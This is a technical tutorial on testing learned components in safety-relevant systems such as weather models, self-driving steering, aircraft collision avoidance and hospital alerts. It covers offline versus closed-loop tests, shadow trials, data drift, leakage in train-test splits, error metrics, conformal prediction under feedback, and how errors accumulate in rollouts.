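# Validating learned components in safety-relevant systems: offline tests, online tests and drift monitoring

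## Learned components, their host systems and the kinds of test

A learned component is a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing by hand. It is often a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes until the outputs are close to a set of examples. The host system is the larger system that supplies the component's inputs and uses its outputs, such as a weather model, car, aircraft or hospital ward. An error in the component can affect a forecast, a car's steering or a decision about a patient, so the people responsible test the component before they rely on it and keep monitoring it afterwards.

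### Four components

In weather forecasting, the usual reason for using a learned component is speed. Jing, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based radiative parameterization scheme*, estimate that calculating the effect of sunlight and heat radiation at every grid point and time step would typically take as much computation as the rest of a weather model. The global model of the China Meteorological Administration therefore runs its radiation code, RRTMG, only once an hour and on a coarser grid. Radiation still takes more time than any other physical process in the model, so Jing and colleagues trained a network to produce RRTMG's heating rates and energy fluxes faster.

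Nobody can write down the full procedure for steering a car. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) wanted to avoid if-then rules about lane markings, guard rails and other cars, so they trained a network on recordings of human drivers. The network takes an image from a front-facing camera and outputs a steering command.

In aircraft, the obstacle can be limited memory. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, looks up a score for each of five advisories (no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right) in a table of over 2 gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) judged this table too large for certified on-board computers, for which a size under 120 megabytes would be acceptable. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, they trained a network to compute the scores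 from the same seven inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both.

A deterioration alert in a hospital estimates the risk that a patient will suddenly get worse. *P-WIN deployment* describes an alert that used electronic health records to estimate this risk every 30 minutes in a children's intensive care unit between January and April 2026. The events it was meant to predict included resuscitation and unplanned intubation. Doctors know many of the warning signs, but no one has a formula that turns a patient's record into a reliable probability.

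### Surrogates, references and hazards

A surrogate is a learned component used in place of a computation, experiment or physical process that takes more time or resources. An emulator is a surrogate trained to reproduce the output of an existing program. The radiation network is an emulator, and so is the aircraft network if a table and its lookup rule count as a program. The steering network and the hospital alert are learned components but not surrogates, because they don't replace a slower calculation.

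The developers of an emulator can produce correct answers for testing by running the original. Jing and colleagues ran forecasts across the whole of 2022 and collected about 60 terabytes of examples for sunlight and 76 for heat radiation. Julian and colleagues could compare their network with the table at all 120 million of its grid points. The P-WIN evaluation, however, depended on patients falling ill, and three months in the unit yielded 99 critical events.

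The reference is the program, measurement or label whose output counts as correct in a test. Write $f$ for the component, $g$ for the reference and $x$ for an input. The one-step error is then

$$e(x) = f(x) - g(x).$$

In use, the component's output helps to determine what it receives next. If $H$ stands for everything else the host system does in one step, then

$$x_{t+1} = H(x_t, f(x_t)),$$

and a rollout is a run of many such steps. An offline test, which engineers also call open-loop, takes its inputs from storage. Those inputs came from a run in which $g$, or a human driver, was in charge, and nothing that $f$ returns can alter them. An online test (also "closed-loop" or "coupled") lets the second equation run. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, draw the same line for steering networks: offline, the tester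 measures the prediction error; online, the tester looks for violations of requirements on the whole car.

Those requirements concern hazards, which are states of the host system from which harm can follow, such as a car outside its lane or a deteriorating patient left unattended. Hazards are distinct from the component's errors, and someone has to decide where a hazard begins. Ul Haq and colleagues count a safety violation once the car is 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. In Bojarski and colleagues' simulator, a virtual driver takes over at one metre.

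The operating domain is the range of conditions in which the responsible body has approved the component for use. *Robustness of Neural Network Emulations of Radiative Transfer Parameterizations* (Belochitski and Krasnopolsky, 2021) argues that describing an emulator's domain only by the component's own inputs, such as a temperature range, is too narrow. The states that reach a radiation emulator depend on the entire atmospheric model around it, including its cloud scheme, its equations of motion and the settings of both. If a developer changes any of these, the model may enter states that were absent from the training data, even if the emulator is unchanged. On that view, approval should apply to a component in a particular version of a particular host.

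### Agreement with the reference and agreement with the world

A small one-step error means that the component agrees with its reference. It does not show that the reference is right, because an emulator can copy a flawed program perfectly.

Several layers of approximation can separate a radiation code from the physics it represents. The starting point is a line-by-line model, which accounts for thousands of individual absorption lines of atmospheric gases. A faster code, RRTM, closely reproduces its results with 256 sample points across the heat-radiation spectrum. RRTMG, the version for global models, reduces these to 140, and the points for sunlight from 224 to 112. Belochitski and Krasnopolsky point out that codes of this type also let radiation travel only up and down within a column of air. An emulator that matched RRTMG exactly would inherit all of these simplifications, and a test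 against RRTMG would show no error.

Belochitski and Krasnopolsky see the purpose of an emulator as functional imitation, meaning that the host model should give physically identical results with the original component and with the copy. This aim is reasonable because scientists have already checked the original and know its faults. However, the case for safety must then show both that the copy is faithful and that the original is good enough, and testing the copy shows only the first.

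A coupled run can be compared both with a run that uses the original component and with observations. *Online Test of a Neural Network Deep Convection Parameterization in ARP-GEM1* (2024) reports five-year simulations with a learned version of a scheme for tall storm clouds. It compares the results with a run that used the original scheme and with satellite measurements of radiation leaving the Earth. As a control, a further run switched off the scheme's effects on temperature and humidity. If the simulated climate hardly changed without them, close agreement between the original and learned schemes would prove very little.

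A learned component can differ from its reference without being at fault. The ACAS Xu table holds scores at grid points, and the system uses the nearest point's scores for states in between, which creates artificial jumps. Julian and colleagues argue that a smooth function can remove some of these jumps, so some of the network's differences from the table may be improvements. Only a test of the whole system in simulated encounters can distinguish these improvements from errors.

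References supplied by people have different flaws. Human drivers wobble on straight roads, so a test that treats their recorded steering angle as correct counts smoother steering as an error. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that checks infants' kidney ultrasounds for obstruction. The label for an obstructed kidney was whether the child eventually needed surgery according to the medical chart, so the reference partly records surgeons' decisions. In pathology, where experts often disagree about the same slide, *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests using a consensus of several pathologists, additional laboratory tests or, where available, the patient's later outcome. Each option makes the label reflect the disease somewhat more closely but usually costs more.

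### Five test modes

Engineers can test a component on stored data, in shadow mode, in a closed loop with a simulator, in a closed loop with real hardware, and in limited live use. Later tests in this list generally cost more, are more dangerous, and involve more of the real system.

Tests on stored data are inexpensive and repeatable, and one set of recordings can be used for every new version of the component. However, the component's outputs don't change the recorded inputs, so these tests can't show how the component would affect its own later inputs. Stored data can also differ from live data in mundane ways that are easy to miss. For example, *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running predictive models inside a hospital's record system, notes that a field that appears to be available in the data warehouse may not be accessible when the live system needs it.

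Shadow mode means running the component on live inputs without acting on its outputs. The test is still open-loop, because the outputs do not feed back into the system, but the inputs arrive at the pace and in the condition of daily use. During the trial that Kwong and colleagues ran from August to December 2020, the clinical team treated patients as usual while a separate research group recorded the network's predictions, which the clinicians did not see. Hospitals also call this a silent trial, silent evaluation, shadow trial or shadow evaluation (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*). *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* gathered 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025 and found no formal guidelines for conducting them. Relatively few of the evaluations reported checking the outputs against what was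 clinically true of the patients on site.

Shadow mode mostly takes staff and time. In American hospitals it also takes paperwork, because the ethics board has to determine whether the software counts as a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*. A weather centre that tested an emulator in shadow mode would have to run the original code as well, so it would lose the gain in speed until the test ended. Shadow mode also cannot show how people respond to the outputs. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this point about workload and reporting time, which cannot change while the outputs stay hidden. Similarly, when a network computes steering angles while a human drives, the human keeps the car in its lane, so the network never has to recover from a position that its own mistakes produced.

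A simulator allows closed-loop testing, in which the component's outputs affect its later inputs. Bojarski and colleagues took video from a human-driven car and shifted each frame to look as it would from wherever the network's steering had put the vehicle. Ul Haq and colleagues used a commercial driving simulator, which draws a new image after every steering command. Simulated tests put nobody at risk, and the tester can choose conditions such as snow or fog. However, building the simulator takes labour and running the tests takes computing time. For Ul Haq and colleagues, more than 700 test scenarios took about 350 hours. The tests also cannot reveal problems caused by anything the simulator leaves out. The shifted video treats the ground as flat, which distorts objects that rise above it, such as poles, trees and other cars. The commercial simulator lacks many of the irregularities of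 real roads, such as bumps.

Weather and climate models are unusual because the host is itself a simulation. A coupled test runs the same program that will later produce the forecasts, so the remaining gap is between that program and the atmosphere. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) describes how researchers still tested a learned cloud scheme in stages when they installed it in the ICON climate model. They first checked that inputs and outputs matched between the offline and coupled versions, then ran short simulations while watching for known problems such as a build-up of water vapour, and finally ran simulations of one year and ten years. They took this care because, through feedback, an inconsistency too small to matter offline can destabilise a long coupled run.

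Real hardware adds sensor noise, delays and mechanical parts to the loop. After their network had done well in the simulator, Bojarski and colleagues put it into a test car and measured the fraction of time it steered by itself, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. Such tests need a vehicle, a crew and a way to take back control, and they can be dangerous. They also cover few situations, so they miss most rare combinations of events. ACAS Xu flew on a NASA research aircraft in 2014, but Julian and colleagues assessed their network on millions of simulated encounters, far more than any flight programme could carry out.

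In limited live use, the outputs affect real people. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes a plan for an alert in intensive care. After a period in shadow mode, the hospital switches the alert on bed by bed or unit by unit, names the staff who receive it, fixes in advance how they should respond, and sets rules for stopping. The outputs now affect care and so feed back into later inputs, sometimes by routes the designers may not have expected. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that nurses used the risk information from CHARTwatch, a Canadian deterioration alert, both for monitoring and for deciding which nurse took which patient. Mistakes at this stage can harm patients. A trial in a few beds over a few months cannot show how often a rare failure will occur or how the alert would perform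 in another hospital, and a successful alert prevents some of the events that would have confirmed its predictions.

Few components pass through all five modes. A closed-loop simulation of a ward, for example, would need a model of how nurses and doctors react to an alert. Such a model is hard to build, so developers of hospital systems tend to go from shadow mode to live use.

### Two kinds of data drift, and two confusions

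A component that has passed its tests can still become unreliable because conditions change. Data drift is a change during deployment in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Let $P(x)$ be the distribution of inputs and $P(y \mid x)$ the distribution of correct outputs $y$ for a given input. Together they fix how often each pair of input and correct output occurs:

$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x).$$

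Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$ while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, meaning that the correct answer for a given input has changed. Both distributions can change at once, and some writers call any of these changes concept drift.

Belochitski and Krasnopolsky's study contains examples of both covariate shift and concept drift. They took radiation emulators from 2011, whose training data covered carbon dioxide concentrations from 350 to 380 parts per million, and ran them in a newer model under 2018 conditions, when the concentration was about 409. This was covariate shift, because the emulators received different columns of air but the physics of any given column had not changed. The reference code had also gone through several versions since the emulators were built. Wherever the new code returns a different heating rate for the same column,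 an emulator of the old code has undergone concept drift, even without any change in the atmosphere. The same could happen to the kidney network if surgeons began to operate earlier, because an identical ultrasound image would then have a different label.

A monitor that checks only inputs can detect covariate shift within days, but it cannot detect concept drift, which becomes visible only when correct answers arrive. An engineer can get those answers for an emulator by rerunning the original code, but for a patient they may take months.

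Simulation drift is the growing departure of a coupled simulation from its reference run. It can occur without any data drift, because small errors can feed back through the host and move the simulation away from the reference run even when the outside world has not changed. The component may then receive inputs unlike any in its training data. On a chart of input statistics this looks just like covariate shift, but the component has helped to cause it, and gathering new data from the outside world would not correct it.

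The word "online" is also ambiguous. In online learning, a component's parameters keep changing as new data arrive. Online testing means that the component's outputs influence its later inputs, while its parameters normally stay fixed. A component that learns online can also be tested online, but the result describes a version that may no longer exist a week later.

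## Offline accuracy tests: what they measure and what they hide

The result of an offline test depends on four decisions: what to use as the reference, how to split the data, which metrics to calculate and what score counts as a pass. Getting any one of them wrong can make a poor component look good.

### Choosing the reference

The obvious reference for testing an emulator is the original program, but that test leaves out the program's own error. *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* (2026) compares emulators of programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or pressure vary over space and time. It warns that errors against the true solution may be larger than those it reports. If the program is off by 3% and the emulator differs from it by 1%, the emulator may be off by 2% to 4%.

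The tester can also use measurements where they exist. *Reduced-Order Surrogates for Forced Flexible Mesh Coastal-Ocean Models* (2026) compares a learned sea model with the physics program it imitates, and compares both with readings from observation stations.

### Splitting the data

Developers usually divide their data into a training set to fit the component, a validation set to choose between versions, and a test set held back for the final score. That score describes performance on new cases only if the test cases are new to the component. Leakage occurs when training uses information that would not be available in real use, such as information about the test cases. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found that leakage had affected 294 papers across 17 fields. When they corrected the errors in studies that predict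 civil wars, complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

Splitting a recording into training and test sets easily leaks information between them, because neighbouring frames or time steps are almost identical. Suppose a tester assigns each video frame at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. A test frame has two neighbours, and the chance that at least one is in the training set is $1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%$. A network that has only memorised its training frames will then do well on the test.

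*The frame-level leakage trap* (Woo, 2026) measured this effect on networks that separate an image into surface colour and shading, using 23 scenes from an animated film. Splitting the data by frame instead of by scene raised the scores of three different networks by 1.6 to 2.0 decibels, which makes the mean squared error look about a third smaller than it is. With longer training, the inflation exceeded 10 decibels, a factor of ten in mean squared error. Splitting each scene into an earlier and a later part still inflated the scores, though by less than a random split of frames.

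Separating recordings in time does not help if they show the same place. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examines networks that use a car's sensors to map the lanes and road edges around it. In nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, no drive appears in both the training and test data, but the cars kept returning to the same streets. The paper reports that about 85% of the test samples were within five metres of a training sample, so a network could recognise a street and reproduce the map it had memorised. When the researchers used separate areas for training and testing, some methods lost more than 45 points on a 100-point accuracy scale.

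Sharing operating conditions between training and test data can inflate accuracy in the same way. Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines*, re-examined a detector that uses pressure readings to tell whether a pipe has no leak, one leak or two. The data came from a six-metre laboratory pipe carrying air and water at 15 combinations of flow speeds. When the training data included every combination and the test used later readings from the same ones, accuracy was 93.3%. When they left one combination at a time out of training and tested the detector on it, accuracy fell to 59.1%, where guessing among three classes would give about 33%. The detector raised a false alarm in 34.1% of the cases without a leak and missed 10.2% of the cases with a leak.

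Suleiman and colleagues had also removed the flow speeds from the detector's inputs, which caused part of this fall. With the flow speeds restored, accuracy on new combinations was still only 62.6%, so the split accounted for about 31 of the 34 lost points. However, each combination and leak class had only one 30-second recording, so a new combination was always a new recording too, and the data cannot show which of the two caused the difficulty.

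The right unit for splitting is whatever will be new when the component is in use:

- **Period.** *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) recommends keeping the final part of the record for testing, ideally a full year so that it includes every season. Another option is to retrain at regular intervals and test each version on the period that follows. A gap between training and test periods reduces leakage further. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026), which deals with environmental sensors, uses seven-day blocks separated by 36 hours. The researchers chose 36 hours because the model's errors were no longer clearly correlated over that interval.
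- **Site.** For a car this means other streets or other cities, and for a hospital alert it means other hospitals. Furtado, Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Taking the Garbage Out of Data-Driven Prediction Across Climate Timescales*, suggest leaving buffer zones between training and test regions, since weather on either side of a boundary is similar.
- **Event.** A storm, a voyage or a patient's stay should fall entirely on one side of the split. An El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, often lasts from one calendar year into the next, so Furtado and colleagues advise defining years by season.

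The split should also come before any other processing. Furtado and colleagues give the example of removing the warming trend from a temperature record whose test period is 2011 to 2024. If the trend is calculated from 1940 to 2024, the processed data already contain information about the test years. In their example, temperatures in the test period came out much cooler than when the trend was calculated from the training years alone.

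### Error metrics

Let $y_i = g(x_i)$ be the reference output for test case $i$, $e_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ the one-step error, and $n$ the number of cases. The most common metrics are

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |e_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2},$$

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i e_i^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

MAE is the mean absolute error, RMSE is the root mean square error, and $\bar{y}$ is the average reference output. A tail quantile describes the large errors. For example, the 99th percentile is the smallest value with at least 99% of the absolute errors at or below it.

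Three simple error patterns show how these metrics differ:

| Error pattern | Bias | MAE | RMSE | 99th percentile | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Alternately +0.1 and −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| +10 in 1% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

A constant error of 0.1 and an error that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 have the same RMSE but different biases. The squared RMSE equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, so an RMSE of 0.1 can come entirely from bias or entirely from scatter. The difference matters once the component runs in a loop, because a bias can accumulate over a rollout while alternating errors may partly cancel.

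The component with rare large errors has the same MAE as the other two. If the quantity were a car's position in metres, this component would be exactly right 99% of the time and ten metres off the other 1%. The RMSE of 1 is some indication of these errors, but the 99th percentile is 0 because exactly 99% of the errors are zero. The 99.5th percentile is 10. Testers therefore need to look at several quantiles and at the worst cases.

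$R^2$ compares the component with a constant prediction equal to the average reference output. A perfect component scores 1, one no better than the constant prediction scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The score also depends on how much the reference outputs vary. An RMSE of 0.1 gives an $R^2$ of 0.99 if the reference outputs have a standard deviation of 1, but an $R^2$ of 0 if their standard deviation is 0.1. A tester can therefore raise $R^2$ by adding cases with more varied reference outputs, without improving the component.

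Retraining the same design can also give a different result. *Physics-informed neural networks in the small-data regime* (2026) repeats each experiment with ten random seeds, which change the training labels and the network's starting values, and examines the lowest scores and negative $R^2$ values as well as the averages. In a safety test, the score must come from the exact trained version that will go into use.

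### What good averages can hide

An average can hide failure in an entire operating regime. If 1% of the test cases have an error of 10, and these are all the snowy cases, the component fails every time it snows. Calculating the metrics separately for each regime, such as snow, night or a particular flow speed, would reveal this. It helps to choose the regimes before the test and to count the cases in each, because a score from five snowy images is unreliable.

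Offline accuracy tests can also miss errors in fine detail. Many developers train networks to minimise the mean squared error. Duraisamy (2026) explains in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* that such a network converges to the average of all the detailed states that fit its coarse input. Suppose the true value for an input is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of 1, while predicting either +1 or −1 gives 2. Training therefore favours 0, even though the true value is never 0. In a flow simulation, this averaging produces an unrealistically smooth field.

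A surrogate may miss detail that hardly affects the RMSE but still matters to the host system. Suppose the reference is $\sin x + 0.01\sin 100x$ and the surrogate returns only $\sin x$. The error is about 1% of the signal, but the missing ripple accounts for half of the mean square of the reference's slope, $\cos x + \cos 100x$. A host that uses slopes, for example to calculate heat flow, would get a seriously wrong value.

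Networks are prone to this kind of error because they learn fine detail slowly. Duraisamy trained one on a sum of four waves of equal strength, and the wave with 15 cycles needed 158 times as many training steps as the wave with one cycle. Duraisamy thinks this helps explain why learned weather models score so well. The usual data have a resolution of about 25 kilometres, and RMSE mostly reflects large weather patterns, so a forecast without storm-sized structure could still get an excellent score. Duraisamy regards learned weather forecasting as a real success but doubts that similar scores in other fields would indicate the same success.

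Tests on more complicated flows support that caution. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking neural surrogates on realistic spatiotemporal multiphysics flows*, tested more than a dozen types of surrogate on 11 sets of simulations that included rocket engines and building fires. Some surrogates correlated highly with the reference but missed important short-lived structures and got totals over the whole flow wrong. To find such faults, *ALETHEIA* (2026) measures error separately for coarse, medium and fine detail, at the boundaries, and in quantities that physics requires to stay constant.

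A conservation check tests whether a surrogate's output obeys a physical law. For example, when a flow carries a pollutant without creating or destroying any, the total mass must stay the same. *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (2026) tracks this total through the simulation, alongside the RMSE and the amount of detail at each scale. The check needs no reference output, so testers can apply it to inputs for which nobody has run the original program. However, a surrogate can pass the check and still be badly wrong, for example by putting a plume with the right mass in the wrong place.

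Testers also need to know how quickly the error grows outside the training range. They can measure this by withholding the hottest days, the highest speeds or an entire city from training and testing on them. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* distinguishes between new streets in familiar cities and entirely new cities, which are harder. Checking the range of each input separately can miss new combinations. In the pipeline experiment, every gas speed and every liquid speed in the test also occurred in the training data, but not in the same combinations, and accuracy fell by more than 30 points.

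### Testing stated uncertainty

Some components predict an interval instead of a single number. Such a component is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the fraction of intervals that contain the reference value. At 90% confidence, for example, about 90% of the intervals should contain it.

Uncertainty estimates can be useful even when they are poorly calibrated. Woo's network estimated an uncertainty for each pixel, and Woo describes its overall calibration as modest, with a correlation of only 0.13. Discarding the 75% of pixels with the highest estimates still reduced the mean squared error on the rest by 77%, while discarding pixels at random brought no improvement. A host system could use estimates like these to help trigger a fallback, but not to determine the probability of a large error.

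Split conformal prediction is a way to build intervals with a guaranteed success rate around the predictions of any component. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure. The tester first sets aside $n$ calibration cases that played no part in training, and calculates a score for each. For a numerical prediction, the score can be the absolute error $s_i = |y_i - f(x_i)|$. The tester then chooses an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$ and finds $\hat{q}$, the $k$-th smallest score, where

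$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The interval for a new input $x$ runs from $f(x) - \hat{q}$ to $f(x) + \hat{q}$. With 99 calibration cases and a failure rate of 10%, $\hat{q}$ is the 90th smallest error.

The guarantee for a new case is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(|y - f(x)| \le \hat{q}\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. It rests on exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the cases is the same in whatever order they are listed. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short proof of the lower limit. Put the new score together with the $n$ calibration scores and rank all $n+1$ from smallest to largest. If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank. The interval contains the correct value if the rank is $k$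 or lower, which has probability $k/(n+1)$. In the example above, this is 90 out of 100.

The proof holds even if the component is inaccurate, though the intervals will then be wide. The amount of data the method needs depends on the chosen failure rate. For 99.9% coverage, it needs at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer, the required score is beyond the largest one in the calibration set, so the interval is infinite.

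The guarantee is also only an average over all cases. Intervals could be right every time in clear weather and wrong every time in fog, and if fog made up 10% of cases, the overall success rate would still be 90%. The same concern applies in medicine. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) uses the method on predicted radiation doses for cancer treatment, where an average guarantee does not ensure the same success rate for every type of patient.

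### Why feedback breaks the guarantee

The calibration cases come from runs in which the reference controlled the system. Once the component takes over, its outputs alter its later inputs, so the new cases follow a different distribution and are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases.

Imagine a steering network whose intervals are correct for 95% of positions near the centre of the lane and 45% of positions near the edge. Human drivers spend 90% of their time near the centre, so coverage on their recordings is

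$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90.$$

The network steers less well and spends only 60% of its time near the centre. Coverage falls to

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.75.$$

The network is as accurate at any given position as it was in the offline test, but its own steering has taken it to difficult positions more often. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) analyses a related problem, in which researchers use a trained model to choose which molecules to test next.

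Researchers have proposed several methods to restore the guarantee. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that predicts the paths of pedestrians who react to it. The method divides possible situations into regions and calibrates each one separately. In the steering example, separate values of $\hat{q}$ for the centre and the edge would restore 90% coverage however often the car visited each. The method also widens the intervals to allow for changes within a region. In simulations with pedestrians, its success rate was above 99.5%. However, it needs calibration data from every region, including places that a human driver rarely goes, and it assumes a known limit on how quickly the errors change from one situation to the next.

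*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of coverage depends on how much the distribution of errors changes, so a shift in the inputs doesn't reduce coverage if that distribution stays the same. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies a correction every time the controller changes, because a threshold calibrated with one controller isn't directly valid for the next. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble those the new controller will produce. All of these methods need to measure or assume something about the new controller's effect, and recordings made under the old controller may not provide that information.

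### Pass marks and baselines

The pass mark should depend on how much error the host system can tolerate, and testers should fix it before they see the results. The coastal-ocean study requires that the RMSE against measurements rise by less than 10% when a surrogate replaces the physics program. This ties the surrogate's error to the error that users already accept, but it may be more lenient than it sounds. If the physics program has an RMSE of 10 centimetres, the surrogate may have one of almost 11. If the program's errors are unrelated to the surrogate's differences from the program, their mean squares add, so the surrogate can have an RMS difference from the program of up to $\sqrt{11^2 - 10^2} \approx 4.6$ centimetres and still pass.

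Testers also need a baseline, an alternative method that the learned component should beat. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed research on learned solvers for equations of fluid flow. They found 82 articles that compared a learned solver's speed or computing requirements with those of a conventional method, and 76 claimed that the learned solver did better. They checked each of these claims against two rules. The comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a conventional solver can also run faster by using a coarser grid, which makes it less accurate. The conventional method also had to be efficient for that problem. They judged that 60 of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 made a fair comparison and 2 were doubtful.

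They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The conventional method beat the learned solver in seven of them. In another, a claimed thousandfold speedup shrank to sevenfold.

The search behind these figures ended in April 2023, so they describe an earlier stage of the field. McGreivy and Hakim also left out weather and climate models, and most of the ten studies they repeated were highly cited work on fairly simple problems, so the results may not carry over to harder ones. More recent work tries to make the comparisons more demanding. Mao and colleagues chose flows for which a single simulation typically takes hundreds or thousands of processor hours, so a faster method would be valuable. Duraisamy recommends comparing surrogates with older methods of simplifying a simulation and counting the resources used in training. Comparison with a strong baseline can also show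 that a safety-relevant system doesn't need the learned component. If a coarser version of the original program is just as fast and accurate, the system can use that and avoid the risks the learned component would add.

### What offline tests do well

Offline tests are a quick way to reject bad components. Stored inputs usually resemble the training data, so they are among the easiest the component will receive. If it makes large errors on them, or creates mass from nothing, developers have good reason to reject it before they spend weeks on coupled simulations or put it in a car. Before rejecting it, they should check that the reference is correct where it disagrees with the component. When developers compare two versions on the same recordings, any difference in scores comes from the components, not from differences in weather or traffic.

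Offline tests also help developers locate errors. Each error belongs to a known input, so developers can sort the errors by size, plot them on a map or group them by operating condition. They can change one thing at a time, as Suleiman and colleagues did to separate the effects of the split and the flow-speed inputs. Errors are much harder to locate in a coupled run, where the error at step 500 includes the effects of errors from the previous 499 steps.

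## How component errors grow or fade in the host system

The effect of a one-step error depends on what the host system does with the component's output, and especially on whether the output influences the component's later inputs.

### A chain without feedback

Consider first a host that uses each output once and never feeds it back. Let $q(z)$ be the quantity that the host calculates from an output $z$, and suppose that a change in $z$ changes $q$ by at most $K$ times as much. $K$ is the downstream sensitivity, and

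$$|q(f(x)) - q(g(x))| \le K\,|e(x)|.$$

If a component predicts tomorrow's temperature to within 0.5 degrees, and a power station's planned output changes by at most 30 megawatts per degree, the plan is off by at most 15 megawatts. Sensitivities multiply along a chain, so a further stage with a sensitivity of 0.2 would cut the error to a fifth. When several learned components feed the same calculation, the worst-case error is the sum of the errors they each contribute. This worst case is more likely when their errors share a cause.

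The bound does not help when the host makes a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a car brakes automatically when the time to a collision falls below 2 seconds. If the true time is 1.95 seconds but the component estimates 2.05, the car does not brake. At the threshold, an arbitrarily small change in the component's output can change the action, so no finite $K$ exists. However, if the component is always within 0.1 seconds of the truth, the decision can only be wrong for true times between 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. A tester can count how often the stored data fall in that band, which is more informative about wrong actions than the average error is.

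A similar rule applies when the host picks the option with the best score, as the aircraft collision avoidance network does with its five advisories. If every score is off by less than half the gap between the best option and the runner-up, the choice cannot change. When the gap is very small, a tiny error may change a left turn to a right turn. The two turns then have almost equal scores in the reference, so a single switch may do little harm, but an advisory that changed back and forth every second could be harmful.

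### The feedback recursion

With feedback, the host carries the error from one step into the next. Write $F(x) = H(x, f(x))$ for one full step of the host with the component in place, and $G(x) = H(x, g(x))$ for the same step with the reference. Start two runs from the same state, so that $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$ and $x^*_{t+1} = G(x^*_t)$, and let $d_t$ be the distance between them. Adding and subtracting $G(x_t)$ splits the new difference into two parts:

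$$x_{t+1} - x^*_{t+1} = \big[F(x_t) - G(x_t)\big] + \big[G(x_t) - G(x^*_t)\big].$$

The first bracket is the error that the component adds in this step. Let $\varepsilon$ be its largest size, measured in the host's state. The second bracket is what remains of the old error after the host has processed it. If one step of the host stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor $L$, then

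$$d_{t+1} \le L\,d_t + \varepsilon.$$

Chen and Deng (2026), in *Latent Generative Solvers for Generalizable Long-Term Physics Simulation*, use this recursion to analyse learned simulators that run on their own output. Applying it repeatedly from $d_0 = 0$ gives $\varepsilon$, then $\varepsilon + L\varepsilon$, and after $n$ steps

$$d_n \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1},$$

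or simply $n\varepsilon$ when $L = 1$. For a one-step error of 0.01 the bound is:

| Steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

The components in all three columns have the same offline score, but their errors accumulate differently depending on $L$. At $L = 0.9$ the host shrinks the old error by a tenth at each step, and the total levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-L) = 0.1$. At $L = 1$ old errors don't shrink, so the total grows in proportion to time. At $L = 1.1$ old errors grow by a tenth per step and soon far exceed the new ones.

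The value of extra accuracy also depends on $L$. If developers reduce the one-step error from 0.01 to 0.001, then at $L = 1$ the run can last 500 steps instead of 50 before the bound reaches the same level. At $L = 1.1$ the run can be only about 24 steps longer, because $1.1^{24}$ is close to 10.

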